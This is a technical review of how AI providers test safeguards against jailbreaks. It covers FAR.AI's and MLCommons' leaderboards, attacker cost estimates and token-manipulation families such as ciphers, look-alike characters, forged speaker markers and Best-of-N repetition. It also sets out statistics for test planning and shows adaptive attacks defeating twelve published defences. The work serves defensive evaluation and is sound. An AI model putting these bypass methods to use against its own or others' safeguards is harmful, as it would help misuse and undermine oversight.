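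| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), combines the results of the two searches and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The word "distinct" is misleading because each assembled attack is counted separately, even if it differs from another by only one augmentation. The 385 successes on Grok show that one expert's preferred techniques worked reliably together, which is alarming, but Grok's developer doesn't have 385 separate vulnerabilities to fix.

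The expert also doesn't seem to have found new kinds of weakness. The random and expert-guided attacks had closely matching patterns of success across the ten combinations of domain and vulnerable model (a rank correlation of 0.93). Low-effort random search is therefore a good way for a provider to find out which domains need attention, at least when the safeguards are weak.

#### Two measures of cost

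The costs in the table for Grok and Gemini are simple averages. The researchers divided the money they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so near-copies make a model look cheaper to break. They also estimated what an attacker would spend before finding a first universal jailbreak:

*cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × correction for near-copies*

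The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on the remaining 95 of 103 requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten survives the first screen. Each candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, finding one costs $17.50 on average. If the successful candidates contain only a third as many distinct ideas, the average cost per distinct idea is $52.50.

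On this second measure, Grok costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini between $307 and $581. In biology, however, random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The judge's high miss rate in biology and the providers' filters may each have contributed to that result. Even without a jailbreak, the Gemini and Grok services blocked more than 80% of biology requests before the model could reply.

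The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower bound on the second measure, and with a result of zero, that bound depends on the number of tests. FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap therefore compares a lower bound on one measure with an average on the other. On the second measure alone, the lower bound is about 70 times Grok's cost in cyber and 140 times in chemistry. The models rank the same either way, and the ranking held at every setting the researchers tried.

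*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives a price of $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cyber. But on the second measure, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks are near-copies. The post also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. The report doesn't support this, because an attack had to pass in only one domain to count, and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5. All the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

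### Which techniques act on tokens

Of the four families of token manipulation, FAR.AI's standard covers only character-level changes, and only in part. FAR.AI did not design it around token manipulations. Its transformations include replacing letters with look-alike characters and rewriting the whole text in encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, all of which give the model unfamiliar tokens. The report names only some of the 17 transformations, so the standard may or may not include added spaces and misspellings, which Li and colleagues found so disruptive.

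Optimised suffixes are absent because GCG is one of the excluded search methods. A provider could add them with little compute by preparing them on another model and reusing them unchanged, though such suffixes have transferred poorly to leading models.

The report doesn't mention injected special tokens. The closest technique in the taxonomy is fabricating earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. This aims to cause a similar confusion to Virtual Context, but without any special token. Unusual segmentation is missing too, but this matters little for the four models tested, since users can send them only text.

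A provider could thus meet the standard without having tested a single injected marker or optimised suffix. How serious this is depends on how much token manipulations add to attacks that already rely on persuasion, and the evidence is mixed. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, describes the core techniques as mostly social engineering and pressure, with only marginal gains from scrambled characters and other disguises. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most by experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards, and 19 of them used ciphers to disguise both the request and the reply.

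The two accounts may describe different targets. FAR.AI's successes all came from Grok and Gemini, where persuasion was often enough. An attacker facing strong safeguard classifiers has more reason to disguise the text. The 28 jailbreaks aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from the 19 how common ciphers are. The 19 do suggest that a provider with strong classifiers should give disguised text more weight than its average effect on weaker models would justify.

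### AILuminate and the resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, takes a different approach. Its AILuminate Jailbreak 0.5 measures how much worse a model behaves under attack. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, started with 1,200 plain prompts in 12 hazard categories and recorded the share of safe replies. They then applied every attack technique to every prompt and measured the share again:

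*resilience gap = safe replies at baseline (%) − safe replies under attack (%)*

The published results of one standardised test suite cover 39 unnamed models with public weights. On average, the share of safe replies fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. All 39 models scored lower, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

A single success rate combines a model's weakness to jailbreaks with its trouble handling plain requests, while the gap between baseline and attack results separates them. A model that falls from 95% safe replies at baseline to 75% under attack has a gap of 20 points, and so does one that falls from 70% to 50%. The first needs better protection against jailbreaks, while the second also has trouble with plain requests.

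AILuminate applies each technique to every prompt, so it covers every pairing of the two, which a random sample might not. But it doesn't build the many-part combinations that FAR.AI tests, and it gives each technique equal weight in the average. Two techniques had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. Adding more weak techniques would shrink the gap without making any model safer. With 20 techniques, one that made every safe reply harmful would widen the gap by at most five points. The average could therefore hide a severe weakness to fragmentation, so a provider needs the results for each technique.

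Those results vary widely. All but one of the techniques lowered at least one model's share of safe replies by more than 30 percentage points, and all but one made at least one model's replies safer. Some models may recognise certain techniques as suspicious, or fail to understand the altered prompt.

Like FAR.AI, the MLCommons group omitted optimised suffixes. Version 0.5 includes templates and encodings (a class that covers translation and small character changes), and it tests only single messages in English. The restriction to one message can change which model looks safest. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate on single messages, but the lowest of all, about 8%, when the attacker could continue the conversation. Gemini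 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% on single messages to 73% in longer conversations.

#### Judge errors by attack family

Version 0.5 uses a single model as its judge. Goel and colleagues tested the judge on 921 labelled items altered with the suite's attack techniques. It labelled 17.1% of harmful replies as safe and 29.7% of safe replies as harmful. They accept that these error rates would be too high for a full release.

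These errors could account for much of the measured gap. A judge that flags 29.7% of safe replies would give a perfectly safe model a score of only about 70%, yet the average baseline score was 80%. So either the judge makes fewer false alarms on plain prompts, or the 921 items were unusually hard. In the first case, the score would fall under attack even if the models' behaviour stayed the same. Correcting the average score under attack with the published error rates raises it from 60% to about 81%. Calculating the true gap would require correcting the baseline too, but 19.8 points is too uncertain to use as a measure of how much jailbreaks reduce these models' safety.

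MLCommons drew a similar lesson in its 0.7 release, which offers a taxonomy and a method but no new benchmark scores. It warns that a judge's average accuracy can hide systematic blind spots, and that developers should examine its errors separately for each attack family. This is essential for token manipulations, because a judge may misread a reply in cipher or misjudge one because the request was garbled. If it missed many harmful replies this way, a weak model would look strong. FAR.AI reports its judge's errors by domain and by model but not by technique, so its figures can't show whether this happened.

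The 0.7 taxonomy sorts attacks by how they act on the model and assigns each one to exactly one category, whereas version 0.5 allowed overlaps. Using a single category makes coverage easier to count and audit but fits combined attacks less well. For example, the sample prompt for Virtual Context both imitates a reply and changes the spacing of the request, so a single category would record only one of these techniques. FAR.AI's approach of recording each ingredient suits such attacks better.

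### Why harmful requests need harmless counterparts

Neither suite can detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because both test only whether safeguards fail to stop harm. A model that refused every message would have no universal jailbreaks and would show no drop under attack on AILuminate. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of FAR.AI's harmful requests before the model could reply, even without a jailbreak. That is impressive, but without similar harmless requests for comparison, it doesn't show how precisely the filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

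Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a benchmark that measures both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The benchmark contains 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A panel of judge models grades responses against a checklist written for each prompt, and every model receives one score for risk and another for over-refusal. If two models each resist 95% of the adversarial prompts, but one refuses 2% of the harmless prompts and the other 40%, the second is much less useful for the same level of safety.

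Counterparts are particularly important for token manipulations because harmless users often misspell words, paste text with broken spacing and mix alphabets. A provider could pass a fragmentation test by blocking anything that looks fragmented, including these users' text. *Adversarial Tokenization* shows how easily this can happen: LlamaGuard reacted sharply to harmless questions with GCG suffixes.

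A test suite should apply the same manipulation to harmless requests as to harmful ones. A provider can then compare four versions of each test (harmful and harmless, each with and without the manipulation) to see whether a safeguard responds to the meaning of a request or only to its appearance.

### Other definitions of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI defines universal jailbreaks by how many separate questions they unlock. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes them as jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A jailbreak can meet one definition and fail the other. If a process needs ten answers and a jailbreak has an independent 75% chance of working on each question, the chance of getting all ten at the first attempt is about 6%, though an attacker who can retry would do much better.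 An attack tailored to one project might work from start to finish but fail on most of FAR.AI's requests in that domain.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a graded scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for only one action or target, and three if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyber operation. An attack that passes FAR.AI's cyber test could score differently on this scale depending on which of the 72 requests it unlocked. A report of "no universal jailbreaks found" therefore means little unless the provider also states its definition of "universal", the domain it tested and the judge it used.

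### Training to the test

Published suites let outsiders compare providers on equal terms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Providers' own tests can't supply one while much of the data stays private. A shared suite can also set a minimum standard. FAR.AI built its standard around defences that several providers already use, so it is hard for another provider to argue that it is unrealistic.

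The AI security company Gray Swan released a tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that public results will set off a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The firms that run such comparisons also work for the companies they rank. Gray Swan carries out private evaluations for AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy (Gray Swan, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI tests models for developers before release. These ties are a reason to prefer suites whose methods outsiders can check, though they are not evidence of bias.

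The main objection to published suites is that providers can train to them. A model that has learned to refuse the listed attacks would score well but might still fail against a slight variation. Scores can change quickly. Grok 4.5 came last, with 45.20, on the security index of F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor. On a later version of the board, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High was third with 93.31. The developer may have built much better safeguards or tuned the model to familiar tests, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Suites also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* lists that older collection as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well.

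FAR.AI wants providers to fix the weaknesses found with its suite, and Timm and colleagues suggest generating millions of attacks as data for building safeguards. On this view, training to the test is harmless as long as nobody mistakes meeting the minimum for proof of security. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, removed operational details from the public report and plans to revise the standard. Scale AI keeps some of its FORTRESS prompts private. MLCommons has a hidden official set of prompts for its main safety benchmark, but the baseline prompts in its 0.5 jailbreak test come from the public practice set.

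The reply about minimum standards is convincing for the attacks in a suite. If a provider trains its model on look-alike characters and the model then resists them, real attackers have lost a technique. The reply is less convincing when people use the score to estimate resistance to attacks outside the suite, as they do with a public ranking.

Hidden prompts usually apply known techniques to new requests, so they can show whether a model has memorised particular wording, but not whether it can handle an unfamiliar technique. To test that, a provider has to keep whole techniques out of training. For example, it might train the model on encodings and look-alike characters, then test it on inserted spaces and imitated markers. If the model also refuses the prompts in that test, its training has probably taught it something general about altered text. Otherwise, its good score on the published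 techniques comes mostly from having been trained on them.

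## How many tests are enough

After choosing its techniques, a provider has to decide how many times to try each one. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of safety, and deciding how many attempts are enough is a statistical question.

### Two calculations

Suppose an attack has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case, the attacker succeeds at least once:

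*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is about 60% with 90 attempts and about 98% with 400, even though the attack itself has not improved.

The other calculation starts from test results and works back to *p*. If a provider makes *n* attempts and none succeeds, *p* could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small values ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Therefore:

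*upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean attempts the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Together, the two results let a provider calculate how many tests it needs from the number of attempts an attacker has, *k*, and the overall chance of success it will tolerate, *s*. When *s* is small, *p* has to be below about *s*/*k*, and showing this takes about 3*k*/*s* test attempts, all unsuccessful. If the attacker has 100 attempts and the provider will tolerate a 5% chance, that comes to 6,000 test attempts, or 60 for every one the attacker makes.

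The right value of *k* depends on how many attempts the rest of the service allows. If account monitoring reliably closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker with one account and an attack that works on 1% of attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance would be 63%. Attackers can open more accounts, so a provider should set *k* well above the monitoring cut-off.

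### What repeated attempts have achieved

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurements in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They made random character-level changes to each of 159 HarmBench requests until the model being tested gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000 versions. A model judged the replies, and people checked every reply it flagged.

When the researchers sent each request once in plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on only one request (0.6%). When they tried up to 100 altered versions of each request, the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 50% with 100 versions to 89% with 10,000. Providers have since replaced both models, but the results show how misleading a test with one attempt per request can be.

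Much of the gain came from altering the prompts. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did, depending on the model. When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, they worked only 15% to 46% of the time. A provider therefore learns very little from rerunning a reported jailbreak once and getting a refusal. If a prompt works 15% of the time, the chance of getting only refusals doesn't fall below 5% until the 19th attempt.

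Repeating an unaltered request can also get harmful help from a model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to the small open model Llama 2-7B. A single attempt at each produced no successes by any of their three scoring methods. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. A judge model flagged harmful help for 50% of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. A provider that tries a token manipulation 100 times should therefore try the plain request 100 times too, or it will credit the manipulation with successes that came from repetition.

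All these figures count a request as broken after one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes this from a stricter measure, under which every attempt has to succeed. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. The first measure suits a request where one answer does the damage and the attacker can recognise it. The stricter measure matters more for a long project in which the attacker needs dependable answers and can't tell good ones from bad.

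### Forecasting from a smaller test

Ten thousand attempts per request are expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues found that success followed an approximate power law:

*−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)*

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success rises from 50% at 100 attempts to 71% at 1,000. This halves the logarithm of the success rate. At 10,000 attempts it should halve again, which gives a success rate of 84%. From the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers forecast the final success rates (at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio) with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models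 that turned out weakest.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow growth to differences between requests. Each request has its own chance of success, so early attempts tend to succeed on the easy requests, while the hard ones take many more. The researchers made 100 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests, estimated how the chance of success varied across them, and used that estimate to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 points.

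The obvious alternative is to apply 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* to each request, using its observed success rate as *p*. This had an average error of 12.04 points, because it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts can never succeed. By the rule of three, such a request could have a success rate as high as 3% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts almost always succeeds. For random character changes on GPT-4.1-mini, the simple method predicted 77%, Feng and colleagues predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

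A provider also has to worry about very rare failures among an enormous number of different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, extended the first formula to prompts with different chances:

*chance of at least one harmful output = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

If a few prompts are much more likely than the rest to produce a harmful output, they contribute most of the risk. In one study, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured the probability of a particular harmful output after each prompt. They extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to forecast the highest probability in a larger one. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

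Predicting events nobody had yet observed to within a factor of ten is impressive, but that margin is wide for a release decision. If the forecast is 0.1%, the true value could be from 0.01% to 1%. An attacker who tried that prompt 100 times would have a 1% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower value and a 63% chance at the higher one. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. In a smaller test on sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

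This approach appeals to providers mainly because it works before anything has gone wrong. A prompt that has produced only refusals still has a measurable probability of producing something else, which a provider can track using its model's token probabilities.

### Where extrapolation fails

The power law itself may be wrong. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, tested small open models on 400 AdvBench requests, with 10,000 attempts per request on two of the models. Under a power law, the share of unbroken requests would fall with a constant exponent, but the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. A forecast that assumes a fixed exponent would then underestimate the attacker's success, which may be why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the weakest models.

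Biroli's alternative uses five fitted numbers to describe how resistance varies between requests and between altered versions of the same request. Fitted to 100 versions per request, it predicted the share of requests that would still not be jailbroken after many more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the same two models. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to its weights. A check with character-level changes supported the same structure, but all the models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

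The size of the request set limits any forecast of this kind. Once an attack has broken nearly all of a set of 400 requests, the rest of the curve reflects only the hardest one or two. On one model, with a lenient judge, Biroli reached that point after about 100 attempts. More runs on the same set would then provide no further information about harder requests.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will mark about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts at each, even if every reply was harmless. In Biroli's experiments, one judge flagged 4.4% of a model's replies and another flagged 0.3% of the same replies. People who read a sample without knowing the labels found that 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. A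 formula fitted to the first judge's labels can predict that judge's future labels very accurately but still forecast harm poorly.

A forecast applies only to attempts from the same source as the test. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' prompts differ in kind from the sample. Random sampling also does not represent adaptive attackers, who learn from each refusal.

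### A worked test plan

The illustrative plan below covers the four families of token manipulation, the five risk domains in FAR.AI's standard and three product surfaces: a chat application, the interface for software developers, and an agent that reads files and web pages. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells. At 300 attempts each, the provider needs 18,000 runs.

If no attempt in a cell succeeds, the rule of three limits the success rate in that cell to about 1%. This sounds reassuring, but at 1% an attacker with 100 independent tries succeeds 63% of the time. Tighter limits cost proportionately more:

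| Limit per cell | Clean attempts per cell | Total runs | Total runs if the judge misses a fifth of successes | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 18,000 | 22,500 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 180,000 | 225,000 | 10% |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 5% |

At an illustrative price of 2 cents per attempt, the 0.1% plan would cost $3,600 in computing and the 1% plan $360. A company that trains leading models could afford either plan. Suitable requests and people to check the replies are much scarcer than money. FAR.AI used only 72 requests per domain, so even 300 attempts in a cell would use each request about four times.

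If all three surfaces accept only text, attackers cannot submit unusual segmentations, so a software check of the tokenisers can replace sampling in 15 of the 60 cells and free a quarter of the runs. A provider that also publishes its weights would still have to test unusual segmentation on the bare model.

Each cell's results also need to stay separate. With no successes in 18,000 runs, the provider could pool the cells and report an average success rate below 0.017%. But the average would also be 0.017% if one cell had a rate of 1% and the other 59 had a rate of zero, and an attacker who finds the weak cell will use it.

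#### What the judge misses

If the judge misses 20% of successes, the 1% limit from 300 attempts with no flags covers only the successes it would have caught. The limit on all successes is 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%. To restore the 1% limit, the provider needs 300 ÷ 0.8 = 375 attempts per cell, which brings the table's total to 22,500.

This correction is modest, but it works only if the miss rate is known and the same everywhere. If the judge missed 80% of harmful replies to one family of attacks, the limit for those cells would be 5%. Similarly, MLCommons recommends several variants of each attack because one form of a technique may not be typical of the rest. A provider can measure misses directly by taking replies already known to be harmful, for example from a version of the model without safety training, and pairing them with altered requests. It can then check how many the judge catches in each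 family.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of replies, it will raise about three false alarms in a cell of 300, and only one cell in 20 will have none. At that rate, the 0.1% plan would produce about 1,800 false alarms. People have to read every flagged reply before the provider can count a cell as clean or broken.

Reviewers who read only the flagged replies won't find the harmful ones that the judges missed. In Biroli's audit, people rated 3% of the replies that both judges had passed as harmful (uncertainty range 1% to 9%). At that 3% rate, a cell with no flags in this plan would have a true success rate about three times its supposed limit.

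#### Why attempts on the same request are not independent

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent. This is roughly true of 300 different requests tried once each, but not of 30 requests tried ten times each, because a model that firmly refuses a request the first time will probably refuse it the other nine times.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey statistics:

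*design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)*

The number of attempts per request is *m*, and ρ measures how similar the results on one request are. At 0, a repeat is as informative as a new request, and at 1 it adds nothing. Suppose ρ is 0.5. With ten attempts on each of 30 requests, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so the 300 attempts are worth about 55 independent ones. The limit rises from 1% to about 5.5%. (The correction was built for averages, so it is only a rough guide when there are no successes.)

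The invented value of ρ could be wrong for a given model, but the effect is real. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts needed to break them and found correlations between 0.6 and 0.8 for most pairs of models, so some requests are harder than others. On ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports margins of error that more than tripled once the calculation allowed for the groups, which is equivalent to losing almost nine tenths of the sample. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats repeated answers to one question as a single group.

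Running one prompt 300 times amounts to a single test if the service returns almost the same reply each time. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) suggests checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result near 1 means that few responses are exact copies, though the replies may still share a cause.

An attacker's chance of success under the 1% limit also depends on how success rates vary between requests. The 63% figure holds if every request has a 1% chance on each try. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 tries at a randomly chosen request have only a 1% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker who wants the weak request answered succeeds on the first try. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two cases.

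The plan therefore needs a second part that repeats attempts on a smaller set of requests. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, reducing the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the forecasting error only from 1.7 to 2.9 points. Forty requests with 100 attempts each would take 4,000 runs, or 16,000 if repeated for each family. Those 16,000 runs would nearly double the size of the basic plan, and they would show how quickly success grows with more attempts in any family where some attempts succeed. If no attempts in a family succeed, there is no growth to measure, and tracking token probabilities is the better option.

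### When to run the tests

The families depend on parts of the system that engineers finish at different times, so a provider would be unwise to leave every test until the end.

Testing takes the least work when the engineers are finalising the tokeniser and chat template, because it needs no trained model or statistics. The list of special tokens is finite, so a program can enter the text of each one in every field that accepts outside text and check whether the tokeniser ever returns the real marker. It can also check that each surface uses the standard split. Flaws are easy to repair at this stage, whereas changing the template after training may require retraining the model to recognise the new markers.

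During training, the provider saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. Testing these can show whether a round of training has weakened refusals, and it takes far fewer runs than proving that a failure is rare. The provider can send each checkpoint the same few hundred requests, in plain and altered form, and compare the results request by request so that differences in difficulty cancel out. These requests have to stay out of the training data. The logit gap is a useful early warning because measuring it takes little compute.

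The best time to run the full plan is just before release, on the exact combination of model, template, filters and settings that customers will use. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the versions of the model and tokeniser, the request format and the system instructions with every result. Without that record, nobody can tell later which system passed. They also warn that a check of the judge's accuracy may no longer hold after the judge's underlying model changes, so the judge needs checking again after an upgrade, even if the tested model is the same.

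After release, any change to a safeguard makes some results out of date. A repair to the input handling on one surface affects 20 of the 60 cells, or 6,000 runs at 300 per cell. A new safeguard classifier that covers the whole service affects all 60. The provider should rerun every attack that has worked, but this shows only whether the repair stopped known attacks. A new upper limit requires new requests, because the engineers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

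Repeated testing can produce a clean round by chance, even if the repairs don't work. If the true success rate in a cell is 1%, a round of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of producing no successful jailbreaks. A provider that makes an ineffective repair after each failed round and then tests again has an even chance of a clean round within 14 rounds. It should decide in advance how many rounds it will allow, or increase the number of attempts after each failed round.

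Testing can continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful output in live traffic and forecasting how long the service can continue before the risk becomes unacceptable. Because the sample would then come from real use, their method would depend less on building a test sample that resembles it.

### Dividing effort between token manipulation and other jailbreaks

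Published success rates are a poor guide to how much effort each kind of attack deserves. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike quantities. The number of attempts alone can reverse a ranking. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random character changes did worse on the first attempt than suffixes from a model trained to write them, but were ahead by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, the character changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes. An attack that rewrites requests using persuasive strategies did better than either, at almost 100%.

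The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with 96% success, when replies were scored against a list of refusal phrases. It ranked last, with 2.7%, when a judge model looked for useful help, because many of the replies had only translated the request back into English. A provider that allocated its effort by the first measure would have devoted most of it to the weakest attack.

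Feng and colleagues' results suggest that persuasion deserves at least as much attention as token manipulation, but the two need somewhat different resources. Programs can generate thousands of altered spellings and markers with little effort, while persuasive attacks depend more on skilled people. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. Providers might sensibly give token manipulations most of the machine time and a small part of the experts' time.

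Some of the tests should combine token manipulation with other jailbreak techniques. Hughes and colleagues put many examples of compliance before their altered requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This cut the number of attempts needed to break 74% of the requests from about 6,000 to 274.

A provider can also use early results to decide where to run later tests. It might begin with 50 attempts in each of the 60 cells, or 3,000 runs, and then run the other 15,000 in the cells where replies came closest to harmful help or where a success would do the most damage. In a version of this approach, Jones and colleagues used forecasts from small samples to choose which of two models should write the attack prompts for a larger search. They chose the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the models differed by more than a factor of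 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time. Early results can therefore reveal large differences between attacks, but they are unreliable for small ones.

This flexibility weakens the guarantee for cells that get few attempts. Fifty attempts without a success rule out only success rates above about 6%, and at 6% an attacker with 100 tries would almost always succeed at least once. A provider that moves its effort to other cells should publish the number of attempts in each cell along with the result, so that readers can see which cells it tested only briefly.

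## What adaptive testing by outside experts adds

Three hundred failed attempts put an upper limit on an attack's likely success rate only if the attack stays the same. That limit doesn't apply to attackers who read each refusal, guess what caused it and change the next attempt, because their chance of success tends to rise as they go.

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker gets ten yes-or-no choices right. Someone who guesses all ten at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each attempt, and 300 such attempts would all fail about three times in four. If the attacker can see from the system's responses whether each change helped, they can settle the choices one at a time and need at most 11 attempts. Real safeguards give noisier signals, but an attacker still learns more from a partial answer than from a flat refusal.

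Real attackers also arrive after the developer has finished, so they can study the defence and choose attacks that nobody tested it against.

### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference adaptation makes. The researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 defences with the method that looked most likely to work against it. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

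| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
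| Hidden check that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Some of the contrasts between static and adaptive attacks come from the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign's developers reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a set of agent tasks. An adaptive search on the same tasks succeeded 96% of the time. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time.

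Of the twelve defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten on prompt injection, but two of those results bear directly on token manipulation. With Spotlighting, developers put delimiter tokens around trusted text and tell the model to concentrate on it. Its failure fits the evidence that models follow such markers only partly. Most of the attempts against StruQ and similar trained defences exploited confusion about who was speaking, which forged speaker markers also exploit.

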